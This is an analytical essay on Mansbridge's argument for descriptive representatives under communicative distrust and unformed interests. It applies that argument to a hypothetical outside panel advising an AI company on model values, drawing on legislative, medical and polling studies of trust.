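# Descriptive representatives under distrust and unformed interests, and the case of AI values

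## What does the conditional case for descriptive representatives claim?

A descriptive representative shares the typical experiences or visible characteristics of the group they represent, as when a farmer speaks for farmers in a legislature or a woman speaks for women. Political theorists have long disputed whether such people serve their groups better than able outsiders would. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) argued that they do in certain circumstances, which can also arise outside legislatures.

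Suppose a company that builds an AI model sets up a panel of ten outsiders to advise on how the model should behave. The first candidates are lawyers, ethicists and software engineers. Someone then proposes reserving two of the ten seats, one for a disabled person who relies on the model every day and one for a devout religious believer. The lawyers and ethicists could read about both kinds of life, or interview people who lead them. The company could reasonably ask what a reserved seat would add, and whether that is worth a seat that could have gone to another expert.

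### Who decides what an AI system should value

Much of the panel's work would concern AI value questions, meaning which values an AI system should follow or how it should weigh them when they conflict. OpenAI answers many of these questions in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it made the change because models now face situations that their instructions do not address, and need some understanding of human values to act well in them.

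The five frequently conflict, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), though few people would object to any of them. One passage Mowshowitz quotes concerns whether a model should send an angry email that the user might regret on reflection, ask first, or hold back. Under the Spec, the model may raise the likely regret and help the user think it over, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. Another developer could reasonably draw the line somewhere else. In a March post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values, and that models often work in areas where no answer would strike everyone as morally correct.

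For now the developers make these decisions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build on the models can direct them within those boundaries, and users can do so within the limits the businesses set. In the March post, which predates the reorganization, OpenAI said that every employee could contribute to the drafting and that people from several parts of the company gave final approval. Anthropic, a rival developer, has a similar document for its model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the document plays a direct part in training, and in *Claude’s Constitution* the company calls it the "final authority" on its vision for the model.

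AI companies involve outsiders mostly through consultation. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and had each of them rank four possible replies to prompts on which people might reasonably differ. It then compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's own reviewers adopted some of the resulting proposals, put off others and set the rest aside. Anthropic has instead consulted particular communities. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these talks might inform Claude's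 constitution.

Governments also take an interest, though more often in AI policy than in how a model behaves. California opened an online consultation on AI to every resident in May 2026. The themes with the strongest support were companies' accountability for harm, protection from AI's demand for resources, and safety rules, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The US federal government, however, has taken an intense interest in the values that models express, which it has pursued through executive orders and procurement rules, according to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier and McMullan, 2026). A panel of ten would be one more source of advice, and the company would still decide.

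### Pitkin's objection

The standard argument against reserving seats comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book shaped most later writing on representation. Pitkin contrasts resemblance with substantive representation, which means acting effectively for the interests of the represented, whoever does it. For Pitkin, representation lies in what a person does, and nothing about that follows from whom the person resembles. Mansbridge reports that Pitkin found "no room" in the descriptive idea for "leadership, initiative or creative action". Even Iris Marion Young, a theorist who favored representation for groups, agreed that we can't infer how representatives will act in office from their likeness to their constituents. The disabled member of the AI panel, for example, might sit silent through every meeting or go along with whatever the company's staff propose.

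Early research on legislatures supported Pitkin's view. In the 1970s Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire, then the state with the highest share of women legislators, and found that most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of the US Congress, concluded in 1993 that more Black officeholders would not necessarily bring more representation of Black people's tangible interests.

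Mansbridge accepts all of this, calling the point "incontrovertible", and judges descriptive representation primarily by its effect on substantive representation. Pitkin's objection shows that resemblance does not guarantee good representation, but it leaves open whether resemblance sometimes makes good representation more likely. In Diamond's case, New Hampshire paid its legislators $200 a year and few people competed for the seats, which drew in many older homemakers with little confidence or political ambition. The finding may therefore reflect how the state recruited its legislators as much as what women do in office.

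### Mirroring everyone or adding particular groups

Mansbridge also argues that almost all of Pitkin's case addresses only microcosmic selection, which makes a whole body resemble the population, usually by lottery. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes something of this kind, a citizens' assembly on AI that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Selective descriptive representation instead raises the presence of particular groups that existing selection leaves underrepresented, for example by reserving seats or redrawing electoral districts, and leaves the rest of the body as it was. Mansbridge thinks it is needed only where something in the existing process pushes a group below the share it would get by chance. Recruiting a panel through a technology company's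 professional contacts could easily have that effect on disabled people or religious believers, though someone would have to check whether it did.

The two forms mix in practice. A citizens' jury or assembly is a panel of residents, usually drawn by lottery, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Mansbridge counts citizens' juries as microcosmic, and with a pure lottery they are. But a small lottery can easily miss a minority group. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a random draw of ten people has a 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, chance of leaving it out altogether. With a hundred seats, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. People who accept an invitation to serve may also differ from those who decline. Organizers therefore often balance the draw with quotas for age, region or schooling, and someone must decide which characteristics count. The aim of such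 a jury is still microcosmic, but its method is partly selective, because the quotas protect only the groups on the organizers' list and the presence of other groups still depends on chance. The two reserved seats on the AI panel are entirely selective, since nobody supposes that the ten members mirror the public.

### Deliberation and aggregation

Anyone who chooses which groups should have representatives must decide where to stop. James Morone and Theodore Marmor raised this problem in 1981 when they criticized a law that required the citizen advisory boards of more than 200 American health-planning agencies to be broadly representative of the local population. They wrote that seats for left-handers or redheads would offend common sense, but asked about Lithuanians and the uneducated. Many theorists thought the question of where to stop had no answer. Mansbridge thinks it is fairly easy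 to answer if one first asks what the representative body is doing.

In deliberation, members of a representative body try to understand which policies are good for everyone, which are good for particular groups, and where those groups' interests conflict. They may also find that some interests can change or converge. In aggregation, they settle the remaining conflicts by weight of numbers, usually with a vote. Left-handers therefore need a voice in deliberation when their perspective bears on the decision, such as one about the design of surgical instruments, and weight in aggregation when their interests conflict with other people's. On most other matters they need neither, and the same test applies to Lithuanians and redheads. Mansbridge acknowledges that the test does not settle every case, because people will disagree about which perspectives are relevant. For the AI panel, it still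 gives the proposer something definite to show: that disabled users or believers know something relevant to the model's behavior that the other members are likely to miss.

Mansbridge holds that deliberation needs descriptive representatives far more than aggregation does. A vote counts the same whoever casts it, and a right-handed legislator who expects to lose the next election for ignoring left-handers has enough reason to vote in their interests. A left-handed legislator might fight harder when a bill needs drafting and allies, but on a plain vote accountability can substitute for shared experience. Deliberation is harder to police because nobody knows beforehand which fact or reaction will matter, so constituents cannot easily instruct a representative to raise it or punish one who fails to. People close to the issue have an advantage in noticing it. Right-handers can learn a good deal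 about left-handers' lives by reading about them, talking to them and living with them, but Mansbridge claims that in some circumstances this second-hand knowledge is often not enough.

Mansbridge gives four reasons why a disadvantaged group will usually want seats in proportion to its numbers, even though a single well-placed member could in theory supply a missing perspective. Several members may develop ideas that one alone would not. A lone member may hesitate to voice an unpopular position, or fail to persuade the others that it is widely held. Much of the work happens in committees, and one person cannot sit on all of them. The reason Mansbridge considers most important is that groups disagree internally, and one or two people can rarely convey the range of their opinions. This last problem also affects a panel of ten, where the point about committees hardly applies, because one seat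 for "a religious believer" has to stand for an enormous variety of belief.

The distinction between aggregation and deliberation also helps to sort the existing consultations. OpenAI's 2025 exercise leaned toward aggregation, since participants ranked replies one by one and the researchers looked for shared preferences. OpenAI acknowledged that people had judged these differences in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better results would need more time for deliberation. Members of a deliberative panel face no voters, so the electoral pressure that lets an outsider stand in for a group is missing. That matters less than it would in a legislature, because the panel's votes bind nobody. The panel is useful almost entirely for what its members can find out and explain, which is where Mansbridge expects shared experience to count. But legislators both deliberate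 and decide, whereas the staff who write a model's rules may never attend the panel's discussions, and a point that persuaded the panel may reach them only as a line in a summary.

### The argument and its conditions

Set out in steps, the part of Mansbridge's argument that concerns deliberation runs as follows.

1. A representative body exists mainly to serve the substantive interests of the people it represents, so descriptive representatives must earn their place mainly by helping it do so.
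2. Serving those interests takes both deliberation and aggregation.
3. In aggregation, elections and other forms of accountability can make an outsider vote as a group's interests require.
4. In deliberation, outsiders can often learn a group's perspective, but they tend to fall short when distrust between groups impairs communication or when the group's interests are not yet formed.
5. In those circumstances, people who share the group's experience tend to do better.
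6. Choosing members by group carries costs, and their size depends on the group and on the method of choosing.
7. A body should therefore accept the costs where distrust or unformed interests make the gain in deliberation large enough to outweigh them.

The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, which are both claims of fact. They involve two directions of communication. Vertical communication, between representatives and the people they represent, is damaged by communicative distrust, which stops people in one group from speaking openly to another or being heard accurately. Mansbridge expects a representative with a shared background to repair some of the damage. Communicative distrust differs from low general trust in government, since a person can have little trust in government and still talk freely to a particular official. Horizontal communication, among the members of the deciding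 body, matters most when an interest is uncrystallized, meaning that the issue is new to the agenda, candidates have taken no public positions on it, and parties are not organized around it. Constituents have given no instructions on such an issue, but a member who has lived as they do can draw on that experience when it comes up.

Under this argument, a group's claim to a seat depends on its circumstances. If believers talk frankly with the secular members of the AI panel, and their concerns about the model are already well known and documented, premise 4 does not apply to them, and the case for their seat has to rest on something else. Disabled users might be in a different position if they have learned to expect that designers will not listen, or if the model creates problems for them that no disability organization has yet taken a position on. A critic can accept every premise about deliberation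 and still oppose both seats because they judge the drawbacks too serious, including the risk of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share a nature or outlook that no outsider can have.

Mansbridge thinks descriptive representation is worth its drawbacks under four conditions. Two of them, communicative distrust and uncrystallized interests, are at issue here because they affect the quality of deliberation. The other two are a history in which others thought the group unfit to rule, and a political system that the group sees as having little legitimacy. These support descriptive representatives because their presence affects the group's standing and its attachment to the system. Looking back more than two decades later, Mansbridge (2023), in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, judged that all four conditions still seem relevant in most cases.

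## Does shared experience help people speak candidly across distrust?

Communicative distrust between groups usually stems from their past relations. Mansbridge argues that when one group has long dominated another, members of the dominant group tend to become inattentive or even arrogant toward the subordinate group, whose members learn to distrust them. People who expect nobody to listen may then withhold some of what they know or soften it.

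Suppose a lawyer on the AI panel interviews a blind man who uses the model to read his mail. He has complained to software designers before and nothing changed, so he says the model works fine, mostly. The lawyer notes that he is satisfied. He might have told a blind panel member more, because he would have expected her to take a complaint seriously. She might also have noticed the word "mostly" and asked which letters the model gets wrong.

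A shared background could make people readier to approach a representative and speak openly, and it could help the representative understand what they mean. Mansbridge expects both, because people who have lived through similar things can often read each other's signals and talk in a kind of shorthand, and members of a subordinate group can build trust on their common experience of subordination. Donald Payne, a Black member of Congress, told Carol Swain that his Black constituents felt comfortable with him and could see that he felt comfortable with them. What a representative learns this way can improve a decision only if the representative brings it into the deliberation.

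Mansbridge concludes from this that the deeper the gap in communication between a dominant and a subordinate group, the more descriptive representation it takes to bridge it. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires a way to measure the gap. If researchers infer the gap's depth only from how people treat representatives unlike themselves, the rule becomes circular. Ordinary surveys of trust in government don't help. In the American surveys that Mansbridge cites, women reported no more distrust of government than men did, and Black people no more than white people. Mansbridge suspects that the gap between men and women is smaller than those created by race, ethnicity, nationality or class, but in 1999 knew of no studies of how class affects people's communication with their representatives. By 2023, Mansbridge considered class a growing source of communicative distrust, since working-class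 legislators had become rarer and educated elites had come to dominate the left parties of several countries.

### Senator Bayh and the Equal Rights Amendment

Mansbridge's main example comes from the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed addition to the US Constitution that would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. In 1970 Birch Bayh was arguably the senator most sympathetic to it, and his position on the Judiciary Committee gave him much control over its progress. He suggested that the campaigners adopt wording based on the Fourteenth Amendment, which already protected equal rights regardless of race. They refused because they thought it would weaken the guarantee, though Mansbridge doubts that it would have. Bayh's wording would have cleared up much of the uncertainty about the amendment's effects, and that uncertainty later became a main reason too few states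 ratified it.

The campaigners distrusted Bayh, and the staffer he assigned to the project made this worse. The staffer, a young man from an Ivy League university, reportedly described them as "hysterical". Mansbridge argues that if the Senate had included a powerful progressive woman, the campaigners would have taken her as their mentor, and she would almost certainly have chosen a more tactful assistant. She might even have persuaded them to accept the Fourteenth Amendment wording, in which case the states would very probably have ratified the Equal Rights Amendment.

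This counterfactual has several steps, and nobody can check any of them. The campaigners gave a reason for rejecting the wording, and they might have given the same reason to a woman. Much of the damage seems to have come from one staffer, whom Bayh could have replaced. Mansbridge also allows that the woman senator and the campaigners might have talked the matter through and kept the original wording despite the risk. So the prediction is that they would have had a better discussion, whatever they decided. The example makes it plausible that distrust can lead people to dismiss an ally's proposal too quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a woman in Bayh's place would have prevented this.

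Bayh represented Indiana, but the campaign was national. For campaigners from elsewhere he was a surrogate representative, a legislator who speaks for people outside the district that elected him. Surrogates matter in the United States because voters whose side loses locally can still hope that someone elected elsewhere will argue for it. A surrogate need not share the background of the people he or she speaks for, but Mansbridge thinks descriptive representation is often most useful in this kind of relationship, because members of a subordinate group with an unsympathetic local legislator can turn to a legislator from their own group elsewhere. An aide to Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas, told Swain that Leland had to be "the [Black] Congressman for the entire Southwest".

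Any reserved seat on the AI panel would work this way. Disabled users have no district and would not have elected the disabled member, so that member would have to act as a surrogate for all of them. This can succeed only if disabled users contact the member and the member responds.

### Who contacts whom

People might talk more readily to a representative from their own group for several reasons. A representative who shares their experience understands what they are describing, so they have less to explain. They may feel at ease with someone who looks or sounds like them, even if that person's experiences have been different. They may also expect the representative to take their side.

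These explanations have different implications for who should sit on the panel. If candor depends on loyalty, a sighted campaigner with a long record of working for blind people might do as well as a blind member. If visible similarity is enough, any blind person would put blind users at ease, even one who had never used the model and could not follow their complaints. If candor depends on shared experience, the company has to find out what candidates have lived through, because a wheelchair user may know no more than the lawyers about having a machine read the mail aloud.

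In *Spirals of Trust?* (2002), the political scientist Claudine Gay pooled ten national election surveys from 1980 to 1998 to study contact between Americans and their members of Congress. The sample included 1,900 Black and 13,028 white respondents, of whom 483 Black and 302 white respondents had a Black representative. All of those representatives were Democrats, so Gay compared their constituents only with the constituents of white Democrats. She adjusted for the legislator's voting record and years in office, and for the constituent's party, ideology, age, education and income, among other things. Gay estimated that an average Black Democrat had a 16.7 percent chance of having contacted a Black representative, or of having a family member who had, compared with 8.8 percent for a white representative.

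That is nearly double, and it supports Mansbridge's claim that descriptive representation eases vertical communication. But white constituents also favored representatives of their own race. The average white constituent had a 19.5 percent chance of having contacted a white representative and an 8 percent chance of having contacted a Black one. A history of subordination can't explain white constituents' reluctance, which may reflect prejudice or a belief that Black legislators put Black constituents first. So a preference for talking to one's own group does not by itself show the kind of distrust Mansbridge describes.

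Gay's other results help a little in choosing between the explanations. Among white constituents, 27.6 percent thought a Black representative would be "very helpful" with a problem, compared with 43.1 percent for a white one. Black constituents appeared to expect more help from Black legislators, but this difference disappeared once Gay accounted for those legislators' more liberal voting records. They contacted Black representatives more often without expecting more help from them, which counts somewhat against expected loyalty as the explanation. Their contact also didn't depend on how much warmer they felt toward Black people than toward white people, as it might have if they simply liked dealing with their own group.

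But the surveys can't show that shared experience was responsible. Gay points out that Black legislators may have made themselves easier for Black constituents to reach, for example by opening a downtown office with mostly Black staff, which a white legislator could also do. The survey question also asked only whether people had made contact, so someone who phoned to ask about a late pension check counted the same as someone who described years of mistreatment.

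The political scientist David Broockman published an experiment in 2014 that tested whether a legislator's race affects people's willingness to contact them. He ran it in Maryland, where some legislative districts elect several members, so Black and white legislators represent the same people. According to his summary for Demos, *How Race Influences Citizen Contact With Officerholders*, researchers telephoned thousands of residents and offered them the chance to send a message to a named legislator, randomly chosen to be Black or white. Both Black and white residents were twice as willing to communicate with a legislator of their own race as with one of the other race.

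Because chance determined which legislator each resident heard about, differences between districts can't explain the result. The result is also close to Gay's estimates for both groups, though the method was completely different. But the experiment can't separate the three explanations, since a resident who hears that a legislator is Black may infer something about that person's life, appearance and loyalties at once. Party affiliation also affects contact. Washington Monthly reports that Broockman and Timothy Ryan found that people mostly contact legislators from their own party, even when a legislator from the other party also represents them. Members of the same party may have little else in common, which suggests that expecting agreement is sometimes enough to decide whom people contact.

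The pattern also does not hold for every group. In 1997, Elizabeth Haynes repeated an earlier version of Gay's study for women and found that those represented by a woman were no more likely to contact their representative than those represented by a man. Mansbridge, who reports the finding, takes it as a sign that the gap in communication is smaller between men and women. Her reading fits the rule about deeper gaps, but it would be more convincing if someone had measured the gap separately. Haynes's finding also fits poorly with the Bayh example, which concerns women. Perhaps women in general had no trouble approaching male legislators but campaigners for a contested amendment did, in which case the distrust came from the issue as much as from the group.

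For the AI panel, Haynes's result is a reason not to assume that every underrepresented group will speak more freely to a fellow member. The company could check by having disabled and non-disabled interviewers ask disabled users the same questions and comparing the answers. Many disabilities are invisible, so some disabled interviewers could mention theirs and others could leave it out. If users said more only to interviewers who mentioned a disability, knowing that the interviewer belonged to the group would explain much of the difference. If they also said more to disabled interviewers who didn't mention it, the interviewers' understanding would be the more likely reason.

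### Whether representatives respond

Contacting a surrogate helps only if the surrogate responds to people who cannot vote for them. Broockman asked a Black state legislator for proof that he cared about Black people in general. The legislator replied that he answered every letter from a Black person outside his district and that his white colleagues did not. *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests* (Broockman, 2013) tested this claim with an experiment. Broockman emailed all 6,928 state legislators in the United States under the name Tyrone Washington, which strongly suggests a Black sender, and asked how to get unemployment benefits. He randomly varied whether the sender claimed to live in the legislator's district or in a distant city in the same state.

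The analysis covered 5,593 legislators, 364 of them Black, after exclusions, mostly of legislators who might have seen a colleague's copy of the email. Overall, legislators replied to 55.5 percent of emails from inside their districts and 28.9 percent of those from outside. The reply rate for emails from outside the district was 27.5 percentage points lower among non-Black legislators, but only 14.7 points lower among Black legislators. Broockman concludes that Black legislators depend less on political reward when they help Black people.

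The raw response rates are less favorable to Black legislators than that comparison suggests. Broockman's estimates imply that Black legislators answered about 46 percent of the emails from inside their districts, while other legislators answered 56 percent. For emails from outside, the rates were about 32 and 29 percent. Black legislators' response rate therefore dropped less mainly because it started lower, and a Black person writing to a distant legislator was only slightly more likely to get a reply from a Black one. However, the two groups served very different districts, and most of the non-Black legislators represented places that would rarely elect a Black candidate. Broockman therefore matched legislators by party and by their districts' income and Black population. In the matched sample, the two groups answered their own constituents at similar rates, and the difference between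 their drops grew to 18.5 percentage points. This comparison is better, though it uses far fewer legislators.

The experiment had no white sender, because there were too few Black legislators to divide among more conditions. The results therefore can't directly rule out that Black legislators were more willing to help unemployed strangers of any race. Broockman gives some evidence against this explanation. Non-Black Democratic legislators, who support unemployment benefits more strongly than Republicans, were no more responsive than Republicans to emails from outside their districts. Black legislators might also have answered distant emails because they hoped to run for statewide office and would need Black votes everywhere, but the result held even in states where a Black Democrat had little hope of winning such a race. *Responsiveness to Coethnics and Cominorities*, a later email experiment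 covering 49 states, reports that Latino legislators favored Latino constituents and those from other minorities in their replies, but there were too few Latino legislators to be sure.

Of the three explanations, Broockman's experiment bears most directly on loyalty. It suggests that Black people have some grounds for expecting a distant Black legislator to care about them. But it can't show whether they would tell that legislator more, or whether the legislator would understand them better, because a request for help with a benefits form takes very little candor to write and no shared experience to answer.

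### Black patients and their doctors in Oakland

The cleanest test of the mechanism comes from medicine, where distrust has a well-known history. From 1932 to 1972, US government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) asked whether Black men would accept more preventive care from a Black doctor. They recruited men at barbershops and flea markets in and around Oakland, California, and offered them free screening at a clinic set up for the study. About half came, and 637 completed the study. The men who came were poorer and less healthy on average than those who stayed away.

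Each man sat alone with a tablet that showed a photograph of his randomly assigned doctor. All 14 doctors were men, of whom six were Black and eight were white or Asian American. The patient used the tablet to choose which of four screening tests he wanted and whether he wanted a flu shot. He could change his choices when he met the doctor, who had been told to encourage every patient to accept everything offered.

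The photograph made no detectable difference to what the men chose. Meeting the doctor made a large one. Men who met a non-Black doctor took 53 percent of the four tests on average, and those who met a Black doctor took about 18 percentage points more. The clearest effects were on services that required a needle or a finger prick:

| Service | Chosen after meeting a non-Black doctor | Increase with a Black doctor |
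|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72% | 11 points |
| Body mass index | 60% | 16 points |
| Diabetes test | 42% | 20 points |
| Cholesterol test | 36% | 26 points |
| Flu shot (no payment offered) | 18% | 10 points |

With only 14 doctors, chance could easily explain the differences in blood pressure and body mass index, but it is less likely to explain the other three. Among patients who saw non-Black doctors, the share who wanted the cholesterol test barely changed, from 35 percent before the meeting to 36 percent afterward.

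The experiment is especially useful here because the men saw the doctor's photograph before they met him. If seeing a Black face were enough to put them at ease, or if they had assumed that a Black doctor would be on their side, they should have chosen more tests at the tablet. They didn't, so something in the conversation seems to have mattered. The test is imperfect, because a man who knew he was about to meet the doctor could have put off deciding whether to trust him. Still, none of the political studies separates the effect of a first impression from the effect of a conversation.

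Something other than shared experience could explain the better conversations, and Alsan and colleagues considered several alternatives. Patients rated both groups of doctors equally highly, and visits to Black doctors were not appreciably longer once the researchers allowed for the extra tests. If the Black doctors had simply been better at the job, they should also have persuaded patients from other backgrounds, but the 12 such patients who ended up at the clinic were 20 percentage points less likely to choose the invasive services if they had a Black doctor. Twelve patients are far too few to settle the matter.

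Practice might explain the result instead, and outsiders can acquire it. The Black doctors were more likely to see Black men regularly at work, and perhaps they had learned how to talk to them. But doctors with more of this experience did no better in the study, and the non-Black doctors did not catch up while the clinic ran. This is some of the best support for Mansbridge's claim that second-hand knowledge often falls short, though a few Saturdays gave the non-Black doctors little time to learn. The Black doctors and their patients had little schooling in common, since more than half of the patients had no education beyond high school. Patients who were close to their doctor in age or education responded no differently, but the researchers had not assigned doctors on that basis.

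The experiment provides limited evidence about candor. Agreeing to a cholesterol test shows that a patient believed his doctor, but a representative needs people to tell her things. Alsan and colleagues also found that men with a Black doctor were about 10 percentage points more likely to try to discuss matters other than the screening, and that the doctors' notes were about 9 points more likely to mention personal or unrelated health matters. Both estimates are imprecise, but they point in the direction Mansbridge expects and are the closest thing to a direct measure of candor in these studies.

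Alsan and colleagues also surveyed 1,490 Black and white men with similar levels of education. When asked which doctor was the most qualified, both groups chose one of their own race about half the time. When asked which doctor would understand their concerns, nearly 65 percent of Black men and 70 percent of white men chose one of their own race. White men's preference was again at least as strong as Black men's, just as white constituents' had been with their legislators. Such a preference doesn't prove communicative distrust, and a group shouldn't get a reserved seat only because its members say they would rather talk to each other.

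Evidence from ordinary medical practice is mixed. Alsan and colleagues cite two studies in which hospital patients were less likely to die when their doctor shared their sex or race, but also an inconclusive 2009 review of 30 observational studies. The patients at the Oakland clinic had particular reasons for distrust and faced decisions in which trust in the doctor mattered a great deal, so an effect there does not mean that religious believers would speak candidly to a religious member of the AI panel.

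### From one member to the institution

People may come to trust a representative without trusting the institution the representative belongs to. The political scientist Katherine Tate makes this point in an essay that Mansbridge discussed in 2023. According to Tate, Black constituents feel better represented by Black legislators but do not trust the wider system more. Women may rate women representatives more favorably without feeling that they themselves have more influence over politics. Mansbridge agrees and admits she gave such limits too little attention in 1999.

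Gay's surveys support Tate on this. Black constituents with a Black representative were no more likely than others to approve of Congress. The only exception was among Black conservatives, whose approval was less than three points lower when their representative was Black. Gay suggests that people understand how little one member out of 435 can change, whereas a mayor can redirect a whole city government. Local evidence is more favorable. Heideman, in *Race, Place, and Descriptive Representation*, surveyed residents of several dozen American cities and found that having a representative of their own race improved their attitudes toward local government. People also have to know who represents them. *Public Perceptions of Minority Inclusion and Feelings of Political Efficacy* argues that voters' beliefs about who holds office probably affect their political attitudes more than who actually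 does, and that those beliefs are often wrong.

A disabled member of the AI panel would be one of ten advisers, with no power to change the model and probably little public profile. If Gay is right about Congress, the appointment would do little to improve disabled users' opinion of the company. It could still help some of them speak frankly to the member, and this part of Mansbridge's argument depends only on that.

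The member would then have to pass on what they said, and none of these studies tested whether legislators repeat in debate what constituents tell them. Broockman does explain how contact could affect a debate: in a district that was half Black and half white, a Black legislator would hear from twice as many Black constituents as white ones, and a white legislator would hear the reverse, so they could arrive with different ideas of what the district wanted. Legislators have offices and staff to receive these messages. A panel member has neither unless the company pays for them, and without regular contact with other disabled users, the member can report only their own experience. Distrust may also reappear inside the panel. Someone who has learned from years of complaining that designers don't listen might tell the other nine members that the model mostly works fine, much as the blind man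 told the lawyer.

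## Does distrust over AI run between social groups?

Most Americans distrust both the companies that build AI and the government that would have to regulate them. But Mansbridge's first condition concerns distrust that keeps particular groups from communicating, so widespread distrust alone does not meet it. If everyone were equally suspicious of the company that runs the AI panel, the blind man might speak as openly to the sighted lawyer as to a blind member. A reserved seat helps people speak candidly only if their group finds it harder than others to talk to the kind of people who usually sit on such panels.

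### Trust in companies and regulators

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59 percent answered "not too much" or "none", and 8 percent answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit". The corresponding figures for confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively were 67 percent and 5 percent.

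Even the more trusting groups are mostly distrustful. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Republicans were the most trusting political group, at 35 percent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent of the 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 80 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among Republicans and at least 64 percent in every age group.

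The best-documented gap is between the parties. In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked about 3,600 people how much they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. The public was almost evenly split, with 44 percent expressing at least some trust and 47 percent little or none. But 54 percent of Republicans trusted the US to do it, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025). The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54 percent of Democrats trusted and 52 percent of Republicans did not.

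The 18-point gap is large but recent. In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats lacked confidence. The parties had the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more likely to lack confidence in them. The Harris Poll (2026) partly attributes Republicans' greater trust in these companies to the administration's embrace of AI.

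A gap that reverses within two years, as the presidency changes hands, looks more like a judgment about who is in charge than a legacy of one group's domination over another. Party could still affect whom people talk to, as it does when they contact legislators, so a panel of only Democrats might hear little from Republicans. The company could fix that by choosing experts from both parties, without reserving seats.

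### Income, schooling, gender and race

For most other social divisions, the available figures measure only something close to trust in AI companies. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults about how much they trusted the information AI provides. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether they supported industry funding for AI research.

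| Group | Has some or a lot of trust in AI information (NORC) | Supports industry funding for AI research (Eom and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54% | 60% |
| Women | 46% | 45% |
| High school or less | 41% | 39% |
| Some college | 48% | 51% |
| Four-year degree or more | 61% | 61% |
| Lowest income band | 35% (under $30,000) | 46% (under $35,000) |
| Highest income band | 58% ($100,000 or more) | 68% ($200,000 or more) |

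Answers to both questions differ by 20 points or more across levels of income and schooling. A third poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found an income gap. It surveyed 1,397 adults in March, and 36 percent of those with household incomes under $50,000 thought they could "hardly ever" trust information generated by AI, compared with 17 percent of those above $200,000. The share was 27 percent among both men and women, so the evidence of a gender gap is less consistent.

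None of this directly measures trust in companies. In NORC's survey, 55 percent of people under 30 had at least some trust in AI information, level with the most trusting age group. But only 20 percent of people under 30 told Gallup that they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30 percent a year earlier, and 41 percent had no trust in them. Someone can evidently trust a chatbot's information while distrusting the business behind it. People on low incomes could do the reverse, trusting the businesses more than the information.

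Lower trust may also reflect less experience with AI. NORC found that 80 percent of daily users trusted AI information, compared with 20 percent of people who never used it. It also found that people with less schooling used AI less. The answers to Eom and colleagues' question about research funding fit this explanation fairly well. Support was 22 percentage points lower in the poorest group than in the richest, but opposition was only about 9 points higher. The rest of the difference came from people who neither agreed nor disagreed, who may have had no strong opinion about who pays for AI research.

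The data on race are too coarse to settle much. NORC found no difference by race or ethnicity in trust in AI information. But elsewhere in its report, it compares Hispanic people, non-Hispanic white people and everyone else, which puts Black and Asian respondents in one category. These two groups may view AI quite differently. In Pew's survey, 41 percent of Asian adults expected AI to affect them personally for the better, about twice the share of Black adults. Combining the two groups could easily hide a gap between Black and white Americans.

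### Distrust and silence

Even perfect figures on trust in AI companies would not show whether distrust hinders communication. Mansbridge warns that surveys of trust in government can miss a serious gap in communication, and the same applies here. Such figures can also suggest a gap that doesn't exist, because people who distrust a company are sometimes very keen to tell it why.

The questions above didn't cover whom people would speak to openly. Privacy is the closest thing to a reason for holding back. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Among people who didn't use chatbots, 54 percent said a major reason was concern about how their information would be used. People with that worry might well be guarded in an interview with an AI developer. But a worry shared by seven in ten adults can hardly be confined to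 one social group. Nor would a panel member from the same background as the interviewee remove it, since the company would still receive whatever the member passed on.

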